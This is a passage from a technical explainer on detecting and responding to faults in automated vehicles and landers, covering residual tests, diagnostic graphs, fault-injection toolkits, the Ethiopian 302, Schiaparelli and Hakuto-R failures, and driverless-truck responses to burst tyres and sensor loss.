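ν is the list of differences between the measured and predicted readings. S is their covariance matrix, which describes how large the differences should be and how they vary together. For a single reading, the formula divides the residual by its expected standard deviation and squares the result. If the standard deviation in the steering example is 0.8 degrees per second, this gives (3.0/0.8)², or about 14.1.

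In a fault-free car whose errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a single reading will exceed 10.8 only once in 1,000 tests. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm for a value of 14.1. If it tested two readings together, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate would be 13.8.

Even if only one test in 1,000 gives a false alarm, a monitor that runs ten tests a second, or 36,000 an hour, will raise 36 false alarms an hour. A taxi that stopped for each of them would be useless and probably dangerous. If the errors are independent, requiring three failed tests in a row reduces the probability to 0.001³, or one in a billion, which is about one false alarm in 28,000 hours of driving.

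The errors are often not independent, because a crosswind, a sloping road or a mistake in the model affects many tests in a row. Suppose a car with no fault still fails 36 tests an hour, but each failure gives the next test a 50% chance of failing too. The failures will form about 18 runs an hour, and a quarter of them will last at least three tests. The three-in-a-row rule will then produce four or five false alarms an hour.

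Wang and colleagues found a lasting error in their filter, which modelled one car following another. The following car responded to the one ahead after a delay, and the filter ignored any change of speed during that delay. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the delay is 0.5 seconds, for example, the prediction is wrong by 1 m/s. The prediction errors were therefore not centred on zero, which made the chi-square test too strict on one side and too lenient on the other.

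They replaced the test with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal errors wherever they are centred. To compare the methods, they added sudden jumps, noise, constant offsets and gradual drifts to speed and position data. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random faulty reading as more abnormal than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

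| Method, with the smallest faults and a 1.5-second delay | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chi-square test, ignoring the car ahead | 0.721 |
| Chi-square test, with a model of how drivers follow the car ahead | 0.888 |
| Learned boundary, with the same model | 0.894 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the better physical model rather than from machine learning. However, the comparison favors the physical model because Wang and colleagues also used it to generate the following car's movements. A real driver or controller would not match the model so closely.

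Waiting for several failures also delays the alarm. If a fault makes every test fail, the three-in-a-row rule raises an alarm within 0.3 seconds, during which a taxi at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres. If the fault is less clear and makes only half the tests fail, getting three failures in a row takes 14 tests on average, or 1.4 seconds. That is longer than the roughly one second the taxi that lost its wheel had before it could enter the next lane.

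A rule that requires any three failures in the last five tests detects an unclear fault sooner. It raises an alarm within half a second in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for a rule that requires three in a row. If errors are independent, it would still produce only about one false alarm in 4,600 hours. HALO uses a rule of this type when overtaking. Its obstacle detector sometimes reported wrongly that the other car was safely behind, so HALO moves back across only if enough of the latest distance readings show a gap of at least 30 metres.

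### Combining the results of many tests

One fault can cause many tests to fail, including tests on components that work. To find the source, Antonante and colleagues organise the tests into a diagnostic graph. The graph contains the modules of a perception system, such as a lidar-based obstacle detector, their outputs, and the ways each can fail. It connects every test to the failures that could affect its result. The tests check only whether a module's outputs are plausible and consistent with other outputs, so the method requires no knowledge of how the module works internally.

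Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a camera, a lidar and a radar, and checks whether each pair of readings matches. The camera's reading differs from those of the lidar and radar, which match each other. A faulty camera would explain all three results. The lidar and radar could both be wrong by the same amount, but that would take two faults. The simplest version of the method selects the smallest set of faults that explains the results, so it identifies the camera as faulty.

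A given set of tests can locate only a limited number of faults. Antonante and colleagues draw on a theory of computers that test one another, in which locating t faults with certainty requires at least 2t + 1 computers, so one fault requires at least three and two faults require at least five. Other versions of their method calculate which faults are most probable, or train a neural network to predict the faults from the graph.

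Researchers tested the method by recreating perception failures in a driving simulator running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Some of the algorithms were more accurate than common alternatives and detected failures early enough to stop the car before a crash in realistic scenarios. The algorithms typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h moves about 14 centimetres. The results suggest that a car has time for this kind of reasoning, although they come from simulated perception errors rather than physically damaged vehicles.

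Physical damage is difficult for the smallest-set rule because one event can break several components. If debris hits the front of a car, it may knock both the lidar and radar out of alignment. The rule counts this as two faults and ranks any single fault that fits the evidence above it, so the monitor could wrongly report a fault in a working camera. The crew of Qantas flight 32 avoided a similar mistake by treating their many fuel messages as effects of one burst engine. Engineers could add "damage to the front of the car" to the graph as a single fault, but only if they anticipated it.

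Orf and colleagues use a simpler method to combine results on their shuttles. Each monitor reports one of five states: OK, warning, error, ignore or unknown. The system groups these reports, taking account of which components depend on others and what the shuttle is doing. For instance, it can ignore components that are irrelevant while the shuttle waits at a stop. The "unknown" state is particularly useful after physical damage, when a monitor may have lost the data it needs and should not report OK.

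### Where to put a monitor

A monitor is of little use if the fault it should detect also disables it, so engineers have to consider where each monitor is located and what it shares with the component it checks.

| Monitor | Usual position | Shared failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Range or rate limit | In the program that receives the reading | A crash of that program |
| Heartbeat check | In a separate program, preferably on another computer | Loss of a common power supply or clock |
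| Sensor comparison | Between the sensors and the programs that use them | Damage to a common bracket or cable |
| Model residual | Alongside the controller | A faulty reading that also enters the prediction |
| Diagnostic graph | Downstream of the other monitors | One bad input that affects many tests |

Components can also check themselves. Orf and colleagues note that this can be more accurate because a component has access to its own internal data. But the diagnosis can also be overconfident or affected by the component's fault.

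HALO has two monitoring programs that check each other's heartbeats. One of them, the node health monitor, can stop the car in several ways, depending on which programs still work. It normally has the other monitor arrange a gradual stop. If the other monitor has failed, the node health monitor sends a target speed of zero straight to the speed controller. If the speed controller has failed too, it sends a moderate brake command to the program that communicates with the car's hardware. Without that program, it can only shut off the engine. The hardware is a more independent check because it shuts off the engine by itself if heartbeats from the driving software stop.

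Harder and colleagues acknowledge that HALO assumes its monitors work correctly. They also had too little time at the track to test each part rigorously, so they give recorded examples of successful responses but no rates for missed faults or false alarms.

The published tables also list no HALO safety node that checks wheel speed, which is an input to the speed controller, path tracker and position filter. If a bad wheel-speed reading increased the filter's uncertainty, HALO could switch to satellite positions, but the speed controller would still be using the bad reading.

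The same problem can arise inside a model. Suppose a monitor predicts each hub's speed on a straight road by averaging all four, and one hub jams while the other three turn at 100. The average is 75, so the three working hubs appear to be turning 33% too fast. With a threshold of 15%, the monitor would report faults at all four hubs, detecting the fault without isolating it. If it used the median instead, it would predict 100 and flag only the jammed hub.

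The sensors also have to be physically independent. When a wheel comes off, it may cut the cables to the speed and height sensors at that corner. A gyroscope and accelerometers in the middle of the car are much more likely to survive. The taxi's definition requires any two of three signals, and sensors in the body can measure both the lean and the pull, so the taxi can still detect the lost wheel if those cables are cut.

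### Testing monitors with artificial faults

Engineers need data from faulty vehicles to test how well a monitor works, but such data is scarce. Possenti and colleagues write that public datasets on difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather and underrepresent hardware and software faults, and that most diagnostic models learn from data with this bias.

Their response is a taxonomy of sensor faults and a free toolkit that adds the faults to recorded data. The taxonomy sorts faults by origin:

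- hardware faults, such as a cracked camera lens or an ageing lidar laser
- environmental faults, such as fog, or mud on a sensor's window
- calibration faults, such as a sensor that has shifted out of alignment
- software faults in the sensor's own processing
- synergistic faults, which arise when several causes interact

Sorting faults by origin is useful because similar symptoms can require different responses. Mud and a cracked lens can both obscure part of an image, but washing the lens only removes the mud. A bent bracket is harder to detect because the camera still sends clear pictures on time and passes every heartbeat check. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare the camera's view with another sensor's.

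The toolkit has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. It can insert a fault for a limited number of frames, and it labels every frame with the fault's category, severity and affected subsystem. Researchers can therefore score separately whether a monitor detected the fault, located it in the right subsystem and identified its type. Possenti and colleagues illustrate the faults on recordings from the Boreas driving dataset, but these examples do not measure how well any monitor detects them.

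The toolkit does not cover wheels, brakes, steering or suspension. When a tie rod breaks, the car changes direction, the controller steers against the pull, and both affect every later reading. Altering a recording of an undamaged car cannot reproduce these effects, so to extend the toolkit to these parts, engineers would have to simulate the car's physics or damage a real car on a test track.

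## When a system believes an impossible reading or rejects a true one

Artificial faults test a monitor only against errors that somebody thought to insert. Accidents also show how systems respond to situations their designers did not plan for. In the crashes of an airliner in 2019 and two spacecraft in 2016 and 2023, software either acted on an impossible value or rejected a true one.

A plausibility check is a test of whether a reading is physically possible or consistent with other readings. In its simplest form, it accepts a reading z if

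|z − z₀| ≤ T

where z₀ is the value the software expects and T is the tolerance. The expected value can come from the previous reading, a second sensor or a model of the vehicle. A range limit is the same test with z₀ in the middle of the permitted range.

The tolerance T is hard to choose. Suppose a lander's altimeter normally agrees with the expected altitude to within 50 metres. A tolerance of 100 metres would catch quite small sensor faults, but it would also reject a true reading when the lander crossed the edge of a 3 km cliff. A tolerance of 4 km would accept that reading, but it would also accept a sensor error of 3 km. No value of T can separate the cliff from the sensor error, because the readings are identical.

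The designer therefore needs other evidence and must also decide what a failed check means. A failed check shows that the reading and the expectation disagree, but the error may be in the expectation.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with two vanes, small fins that line up with the airflow, one on each side of the nose.

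Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), reconstructs the next six minutes from the flight recorders. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading fell to 11.1 degrees, rose to 35.7 and then reached 74.5 in three-quarters of a second, while the right reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees.

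The aircraft's computers used the left reading in several other calculations. It set off the captain's stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude on his display too low. It also raised the calculated minimum safe speed on that side above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. A minimum above the maximum is impossible, but no alert followed. The autopilot, which the crew managed to engage for 32 seconds, lowered the nose to accelerate towards this false minimum.

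MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, pushes the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 explains that MCAS used a single angle-of-attack sensor at the time. Once the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up, the false reading was enough to activate it. On the stabiliser's scale, 0 is fully nose-down and 4 is neutral.

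| MCAS activation (UTC) | Duration | Stabiliser position | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 | Trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | About 7 seconds | Down, then back to 2.3 | Trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, which interrupted MCAS |
| 05:40:43 | No movement | 2.3 | Had probably just switched off the electric trim |
| 05:43:21 | About 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1 | Had switched the trim back on |

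With the trim off, the pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons), and the first officer could not move the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft was diving at about 500 knots when the recordings ended, 23 seconds after the fourth activation, and the crash killed everyone on board.

This was the type of unsafe control action in which the controller gives a hazardous command. Pushing the nose down can save a stalling aircraft, but this aircraft was not stalling.

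Other systems on board had already detected a disagreement between the two sides. Below 400 feet, this comparison removed the pitch guidance from both pilots' displays. The guidance returned above that height because the comparison no longer applied. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, worked out that an airspeed disagreement warning appeared five seconds after the stall warning began, and an altitude disagreement warning two seconds later. It concluded that the crew most probably saw neither. The pilots had to notice the conflict and work out what it meant, while MCAS continued to use the left vane.

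Comparing the two vanes would have prevented all four activations, because their readings differed by about 49 degrees or more until just before the end. Boeing's redesigned MCAS stays inactive if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. This introduces a new error, because MCAS will not act if one vane sticks and the aircraft then approaches a real stall. Two readings are not enough to determine which vane is right.

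A physical relationship could help to settle that. In still air with the wings level,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − flight-path angle

The nose was about 15 degrees above the horizon soon after take-off. An angle of attack of 74.5 degrees would have meant that the aircraft was falling along a path 60 degrees below the horizon, but it was climbing. This check would have singled out the left vane. It would need a source of vertical speed that did not depend on that vane, since the left altitude reading was also wrong. It would be least reliable in violent gusts, when the air is moving and a surprising angle of attack may be real.

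On the same flight, the flight management computer detected that the left and right airspeeds differed significantly and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the crew received no explicit alert explaining why. Ignoring the inconsistent data was reasonable, but it left the old thrust command in force for too long. BEA considers that the excessive speed made the aircraft harder to control.

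### Did the vane break off?

The investigators disagree about what went wrong with the left sensor. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, says a foreign object, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off the aircraft. BEA agrees. It says wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of failure modes by the sensor's manufacturer left an impact as the only possible explanation, and that the Ethiopian investigators received these results in September 2019. The NTSB says the Ethiopian investigators left its evidence out of their final report.

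The Ethiopian investigators point instead to electrical and flight-control problems that began 18 days after the airline received the aircraft. Pilots had reported fluctuating altitude and vertical-speed readings, and the aircraft had rolled while on autopilot. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit shut itself down. The report says a bird strike cannot explain any of these problems.

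The bird-strike theory needs to explain only the jump in the left reading, not the earlier problems. Those problems were a reason to investigate an electrical cause, but they don't show that one produced the jump. BEA says an impact would also have broken the wires of the vane's heater, which would explain the anti-ice warning that lit up about four seconds after the readings separated. An electrical fault might also have triggered the warning, and the manufacturer had an interest in the result. Still, on the published evidence, a broken vane seems the more likely explanation.

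According to BEA (2023), BEA and the Ethiopian investigators do agree that MCAS contributed to the crash, although BEA also criticises the crew's actions before MCAS first activated. Whether the vane was missing or its wiring was faulty matters less for designing a check than for preventing the next failure. Anyone standing beside the nose would recognise a missing vane but not a wiring fault, whereas a comparison with the right-hand vane would have detected either.

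### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. Its first problem was a true value that exceeded its sensor's range. Tolker-Nielsen's *EXOMARS 2016* (2017) summarises the findings of the inquiry he chaired as ESA's inspector general.

On 19 October, the lander's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing. The swing was briefly too fast for the inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, so the unit set a flag to indicate that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at that limit, but it was actually swinging back and forth.

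The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up rotation over time, so the error grew for as long as the flag stayed on. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At an illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds adds about 2 degrees of rotation, and 1.1 seconds adds 165. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was nearly upside down, although the lander was soon hanging almost straight beneath its parachute.

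The next error came from the radar altimeter, or rather from how the software used it. The radar measured the distance d to the ground along the lander's axis. To convert this to an altitude h, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's angle φ from the vertical:

h = d cos φ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so with the ground 3.7 km away, the formula gives an altitude of about −3.6 km, which is below the surface of Mars.

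The lander's consistency check failed for more than five seconds because the radar and the inertial unit disagreed. The designers had considered only a radar fault, and had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. After the time-out, the software therefore used the radar data anyway, combined with the wrong orientation. Nothing tested whether the resulting altitude was possible.

The software released the parachute at once, because the altitude was below the limit for doing so. It then started the thrusters and checked whether the lander had lost enough energy to switch them off. Per kilogram, the energy is

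E = gh + v²/2

With Mars's gravity of 3.7 m/s² and an altitude of −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules. Even at 150 m/s, roughly the speed at which the lander hit the ground, the second term is only 11,250 joules. The total was therefore negative, and the software switched off the thrusters. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they had fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander also activated its systems for use on the ground. The lander was still 3.7 km up and fell for another 34 seconds.

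The lander released its parachute at the wrong time and ended its continuous thrust command too soon. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several checks that would have exposed the error. For example, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. The orientation the lander calculated was also impossible, because a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground.

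Detecting the impossible altitude would not have been enough to land safely. If the software had replaced the negative number with zero, it would still have released the parachute. It needed another way to estimate the lander's position, and the inquiry board believed the radar could have provided one by measuring its tilt. With suitable software, a soft landing might have been possible even after the first error.

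The recommended limit on changes in altitude needs careful wording because some sudden jumps are real. A jump from 3.7 km to below the ground is impossible, but a jump from 2 km to 5 km can occur when the ground drops away beneath a lander crossing a cliff, even though the lander itself cannot climb 3 km in a second. A general rule against sudden jumps would have protected Schiaparelli, but it would also reject true readings over rough terrain.

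### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its Hakuto-R Moon lander on 26 April 2023 after the lander rejected a true reading from its laser rangefinder. As the lander flew over the rim of Atlas crater towards its landing site inside, the ground dropped by about 3 km. The rangefinder correctly measured the extra distance, according to *Moon Monday #129*, jatan.space's newsletter on lunar exploration.

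The lander's software compared the reading with an altitude estimate and found a larger difference than its designers had allowed for. It classified the reading as a sensor fault and, according to an ispace statement quoted by Digital Trends, blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on. Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused* explains that ispace had included this filter to protect against faulty sensor hardware.

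ispace (2023) reports that the lander slowed to less than 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned for just before touchdown, but at an altitude of about 5 km, which it estimated as zero. At 1 m/s, it would have needed about 83 minutes to reach the surface. It kept descending until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell. The cliff was only 3 km high, so it cannot account for the whole error, but by then the lander had rejected the measurement that could have corrected any other drift in its estimate.

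Schiaparelli stopped its engines too early and Hakuto-R used up its fuel because their altitude estimates were too low. Braking to touchdown speed was the correct command, but it came at the wrong time. Both landers' altimeters were right, but the designers had designed the software to treat their readings as suspect.

A filter of this kind can keep rejecting correct readings after it wrongly rejects one. If it rejects the first reading beyond the cliff, its estimate stays 3 km too low, so every later reading also looks 3 km too high. The crew of Qantas flight 32 also doubted a true hydraulic message, but they looked at other displays and changed their minds.

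A Kalman filter can include something similar because it tracks its own uncertainty, which should grow the longer the filter goes without accepting a measurement. With the chi-square test's one-in-1,000 threshold, a reading fails if it differs from the prediction by more than about 3.3 standard deviations. A 3 km difference would therefore pass once the expected standard deviation had grown to about 910 metres. The lander would then accept the true altitude, but it would also accept a reading from a broken altimeter that was 3 km out.

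Later readings could help tell a working altimeter from a faulty one. A working altimeter's readings keep falling at the rate the lander descends, while a stuck altimeter repeats the same number. An altimeter with a constant 3 km offset would still pass this test.

After choosing a new landing site, ispace did not adequately account for the terrain along the route, according to Digital Trends. The more direct remedy is to give the software a map of that terrain, so that it can subtract the height of the ground from the lander's own height and predict the jump in measured altitude at the cliff. But if the lander strayed a kilometre off course, it might reach the cliff earlier or later than predicted, and the software would again reject a true reading.

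### Giving plausibility a score

All of these checks either pass or fail. People may instead treat a surprising report as doubtful until they learn more. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) formalises this kind of judgement, which the researchers compare to human intuition. Their method is for roadside sensors that report traffic to automated vehicles, and it scores how plausible it is that each reported object exists. It builds on other researchers' methods, published since at least 2007, for estimating whether an object detected by a vehicle's sensors really exists.

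Each sensor's report divides a total of 1 among three possibilities: the object exists, it does not exist, or the sensor's data are inconclusive. This split depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, describes how well the sensor can detect whether the object is there. It falls if the sensor is unreliable or if the object is blocked from view or outside the sensor's field of view. The second, b, describes how believable the object is, given its position, size and speed and how consistently the sensor has tracked it.

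| Possibility | Share |
|---|---|
| The object exists | ab |
| It does not exist | a(1 − b) |
| The sensor cannot tell | 1 − a |

The limits are soft. The method sets the maximum plausible speed on the road at 80 m/s, for instance, but it keeps an object reported at 100 m/s and multiplies b by e^(−(100 − 80)/80), which is about 0.78. If a is 0.9 and b would otherwise be 0.99, the shares become about 0.69 for existence, 0.21 against and 0.10 undecided. Adding half of the undecided share to the share for existence gives a 74% probability that the object exists.

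The method then combines the sensors using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that treats ignorance separately from disbelief. If a second, equally reliable sensor has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing, the probability falls from 74% to about 20%. If a lorry blocks the second sensor's view, the probability stays at 74%, because a blocked sensor provides no evidence either way. Schiaparelli's software did not make this distinction when it treated a saturated sensor's readings as exact.

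Some rules still have sharp thresholds. The method treats an object as implausible if it is less than 2 metres long and wide but moves faster than 20 m/s, because it assumes that small road users are pedestrians and cyclists. It then moves the whole share for existence to "cannot tell". A wheel that comes off a car at 100 km/h is about 0.7 metres across and initially moves at 28 m/s, so the rule would apply to it. Moving the share is less drastic than discarding the report, but a real and dangerous object would lose much of its score because it is unusual.

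To find faulty sensors, Geissler and colleagues look for patterns in these scores over time. They also count how often each sensor misses an object it should see and how often it reports one it should not be able to see. They diagnose a fault when the average over many five-second intervals differs from the fault-free average by more than chance would explain.

The method was tested in simulation on a stretch of motorway with 12 radars and a junction with two lidars. Turning one radar by a few degrees made objects near it less plausible and caused it to miss more of them. Simulated mud on a lidar had the same two effects. Making one radar too quick to accept false objects, however, raised the number of misses for its neighbours, which were working properly and could not confirm objects that did not exist. Anyone who looked only at the number of misses would have blamed the wrong sensors,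 as the landers' designers did. The method distinguishes the faults by using all the measures together.

Those results are encouraging, but they cover three simulated faults, and the analysis assumes that only one sensor fails at a time. A lorry that hits a gantry could knock several out of alignment at once. Averaging also takes time. The Ethiopian aircraft flew for 76 seconds between the first bad reading and the first MCAS command, whereas Schiaparelli released its parachute about 3 seconds after its software began using the radar.

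The later diagnostic graph that Antonante and colleagues published in 2022 deals more directly with what to blame when a test fails, because it lets engineers list every fault that could have caused the failure. For Schiaparelli's consistency check, the list would include both a bad radar and a bad estimate of orientation. A second test, checking whether the radar was receiving steady echoes from the ground, would then have given evidence that the orientation estimate was wrong.

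## How a system responds once a fault is declared

The vehicle is usually still moving when a monitor declares a fault. If it stops where it is, other traffic may hit it, but damage may keep it from reaching a safer place to stop. Developers therefore give the system several responses and rules for choosing among them.

### The range of responses

| Response | When it makes sense | When it can be dangerous |
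|---|---|---|
| Continue and report | One of two identical sensors fails | Whatever broke the first sensor is about to break the second |
| Reduce speed | A dirty lidar detects objects at only half its usual range | Much faster traffic is approaching from behind |
| Reconfigure control | The steering works but pulls to one side | The system has misjudged the fault |
| Leave the traffic lane | A tyre bursts and the vehicle can still steer | The shoulder is too narrow, or someone is under the vehicle |
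| Stop in lane | The vehicle can brake but cannot follow a path to the shoulder | Drivers behind cannot see it in time |
| Stop at once | The system can no longer detect what is ahead | Another vehicle is close behind, or hard braking would cause a skid |

A vehicle can combine some of these responses, for example by reconfiguring its steering and then using it to reach the shoulder. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg et al., 2023) divides responses into fail-operational ones, which keep the vehicle driving, possibly with reduced functions, and fail-safe ones, which bring it to a safe state.

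The choice of response depends first on the severity of the fault, including how soon it could cause harm. A slightly warm bearing may allow several minutes of driving, while a detached wheel may allow only a second. The system must then rule out any response that needs control the vehicle has lost. A vehicle that cannot steer, for example, cannot pull onto the shoulder. The surroundings can also change which of the remaining responses is best. Stopping in lane may be acceptable on a quiet street but could kill someone just beyond a motorway bend.

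Aurora's automated driving system for trucks links each failed health check to a predetermined response, according to the company's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*. The system also accounts for the state of the whole truck before it acts. Where possible, the truck drives to a "preferred pullover" site on a road beside a busy freeway rather than stopping on the freeway's shoulder.

If the failure clears before the truck reaches the site, the truck continues on its route. This makes sense for a sensor that briefly lost its connection, but not for a loose wheel, which may shake less as the truck slows.

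### A front tyre bursts before a narrow shoulder

Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway when its right front tyre bursts. The truck is 2.6 metres wide and the lane is 3.6 metres wide. The shoulder beside it is 3 metres wide, but in 150 metres the road crosses a bridge, where the shoulder narrows to 1.5 metres. The bridge is 400 metres long, and the shoulder is wide again on the far side. (These numbers are illustrative.)

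If the system takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, the truck stops in a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is its initial speed. With a one-second reaction, hard braking at 4 m/s² takes 124 metres and gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 221 metres.

| Response | Where the truck stops | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard while steering onto the wide shoulder | 26 metres before the bridge | Heavy demands on the damaged front axle |
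| Brake gently onto the narrow shoulder | On the bridge | The truck sticks out at least 1.1 metres into the lane |
| Brake gently and stop in lane | On the bridge | The truck blocks the lane until help arrives |
| Slow to 30 km/h and cross the bridge | On the wide shoulder beyond it | About 40 more seconds of driving on a damaged wheel |

Braking hard to stop before the bridge, the option that looks best on a map, would shift weight onto the front wheels just as the truck needs them to steer, and one of them has a burst tyre. The system would also have to start braking within 1.9 seconds of the burst, which leaves little time to find out how well the truck still steers.

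Stopping half on the narrow shoulder is probably the worst of the four. It leaves 2.5 metres of lane, so a car driver may try to squeeze past, and another truck won't fit.

A better plan is to hold the lane, switch on the hazard lights and brake gently, which keeps both remaining responses available. The truck slows to 30 km/h about 11 seconds after the burst, roughly 50 metres onto the bridge. By then the system has had time to measure how far the truck wanders and how much steering it needs. If the truck stays well inside its half-metre margin on each side, and nothing suggests damage to the brakes or steering, it should continue to the far shoulder. Otherwise it should stop where it is, which takes only about 17 metres from 30 km/h.

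If the truck keeps moving, it clears the bridge about 52 seconds after the burst. With a vehicle coming up behind every six seconds, about nine drivers have to react to a slow truck. If the truck instead stops in its lane and waits half an hour for a repair crew, about 300 vehicles will arrive. A car that fails to brake would hit the stopped truck at 100 km/h, but it would hit the moving truck at a relative speed of 70 km/h, with about half the energy.

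Different surroundings would change the best response. If the bridge were 5 kilometres long, the truck would have to drive on a damaged wheel for ten minutes, and stopping early might be safer. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs 180 metres to stop. An in-lane stop that is tolerable on a straight road is therefore very dangerous where approaching drivers can see only 100 metres ahead.

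### Controlling a damaged vehicle

All of these plans assume that the truck can still follow a path. To do so, the controller has to account for the damage. The simple steering formula used earlier to detect a broken tie rod can be extended to

rate of turn = v(fδ + p) / L

where v is speed, δ is the commanded steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. The new terms are f, the fraction of the command that takes effect, and p, the pull caused by the damage, expressed as an equivalent steering angle. To drive straight, the controller needs

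δ = −p / f

If the damage pulls the truck to the right as strongly as one degree of steering would, the controller must hold one degree to the left, or two if the steering is also only half as effective. Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, similarly describes its response to a burst tyre as "an entirely different steering angle", according to Robotics 24/7's *Kodiak Robotics Demonstrates How Its Autonomous Trucks Respond to Blown-Out Tires*.

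An ordinary controller can find the new angle by correcting each drift as it appears, but it works more smoothly if it has information about the fault. Lodder and colleagues used model predictive control. Every hundredth of a second, their controller uses a model of the car to find the best steering and braking commands for the next 0.3 seconds, then carries out only the first command before planning again. It penalises large commands and errors in position, speed and heading, and stays within limits on steering and acceleration.

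In one simulation, the researchers halved the effect of the steering. The controller still brought the car to the shoulder, but it steered abruptly and reached its limit on how fast it could turn the wheels. When they added the fault to the controller's model and doubled its steering limits, the steering became smoother and the sideways error caused by the fault fell by up to a third. In another simulation, they halved the rear tyres' resistance to sliding sideways. Updating the model to match reduced the largest sideways error by 92%.

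The results show why diagnosis helps, but a real car would not do as well. With the steering fault in its model, the controller kept the error below 0.013 millimetres, but only because the simulated car followed nearly the same equations as that model. The researchers also assumed that the system had already diagnosed the fault and measured its size. A real steering motor may be unable to turn twice as far or twice as fast to compensate. If the diagnosis were wrong, the controller could steer a healthy car twice as sharply as intended.

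Lodder and colleagues also compared two ways of reaching the shoulder from 100 km/h. Braking while moving over stopped the car in 8.2 seconds and 118 metres. Leaving the lane first and then braking took 10.8 seconds and 191 metres, because the car spent an extra 2.6 seconds at full speed. The second method disturbed traffic less, as the vehicle behind needed 7.6 seconds rather than 13.9 to close the gap left by the faulty car. It also put less sideways load on the car, so the researchers recommend it where the surroundings allow, but not where a wide shoulder ends in 150 metres.

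### What Kodiak and Aurora have demonstrated

Kodiak and Aurora have both tested responses on real trucks, but each company chose the faults and reported its own results.

In *Tire blowouts*, Wendel describes how Kodiak prepared for a burst front tyre. Engineers first measured how well a truck steered at low tyre pressures and adjusted the control software. They then drove it with a completely flat tyre flopping off the rim. Finally, the truck pulled a trailer over a spike on a test track, which instantly deflated the left front tyre. The truck stayed within 6 inches (15 cm) of the centre of its lane and stopped 3.1 inches (8 cm) from the centre. A spokesperson told Trucking Dive that Kodiak ran eight tests at about 35 mph (56 km/h).

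A deviation of 15 centimetres would fit easily within the half-metre margin on the bridge, but a truck at 100 km/h has about three times as much kinetic energy as one at 56 km/h. Kodiak also had the truck stop in its lane, to demonstrate precise control and to avoid dragging bare metal across the track. On a highway, Kodiak plans for the truck to stop on the shoulder, which is harder. Wendel claims that the system handles blowouts better than the average human driver, but gives no results for human drivers.

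Kodiak's other demonstration, on a public road, started with a cut cable. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Develops Failsafe to Guide Autonomous Trucks Out of Traffic* (2022), the system checks more than 1,000 processes and components ten times a second, including tyre pressure and oil level. If the main computer stops communicating, a separate safety computer guides the truck to the side of the road. The demonstration is good evidence that the response does not depend on the main computer, but weaker evidence of how well the system detects faults, because a heartbeat check can easily catch a cut cable.

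Aurora began similar tests on Texas highways in June 2022. Its *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes one in which an operator in the cab cuts off the data from the front centre lidar. The system identifies the missing data and classifies the loss as critical. It then turns on the hazard lights, slows down and looks for a wide enough shoulder. Aurora reported dozens of these tests a day, far more than Kodiak could run by bursting tyres. But the truck was undamaged, so the tests did not show whether it could steer after a physical fault.

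By the end of that year, the trucks could also rejoin traffic. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023) explains that a remote specialist first confirms that the truck has stopped safely and resolves the fault if possible. The truck then checks itself again and waits for a gap in traffic. It needs enough clear shoulder to gain speed, so a narrow shoulder is a poor place both to stop and to rejoin traffic.

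Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a case of real damage, in which a vehicle travelling at over 65 mph sideswiped one of the company's trailers between Fort Worth and El Paso. According to Aurora, the system steered away from the approaching vehicle and recognised the collision immediately. The operator on board then took control, slowed down and pulled over, which Aurora says the system would do itself in a truck without an operator.

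### Evidence from trucks without drivers

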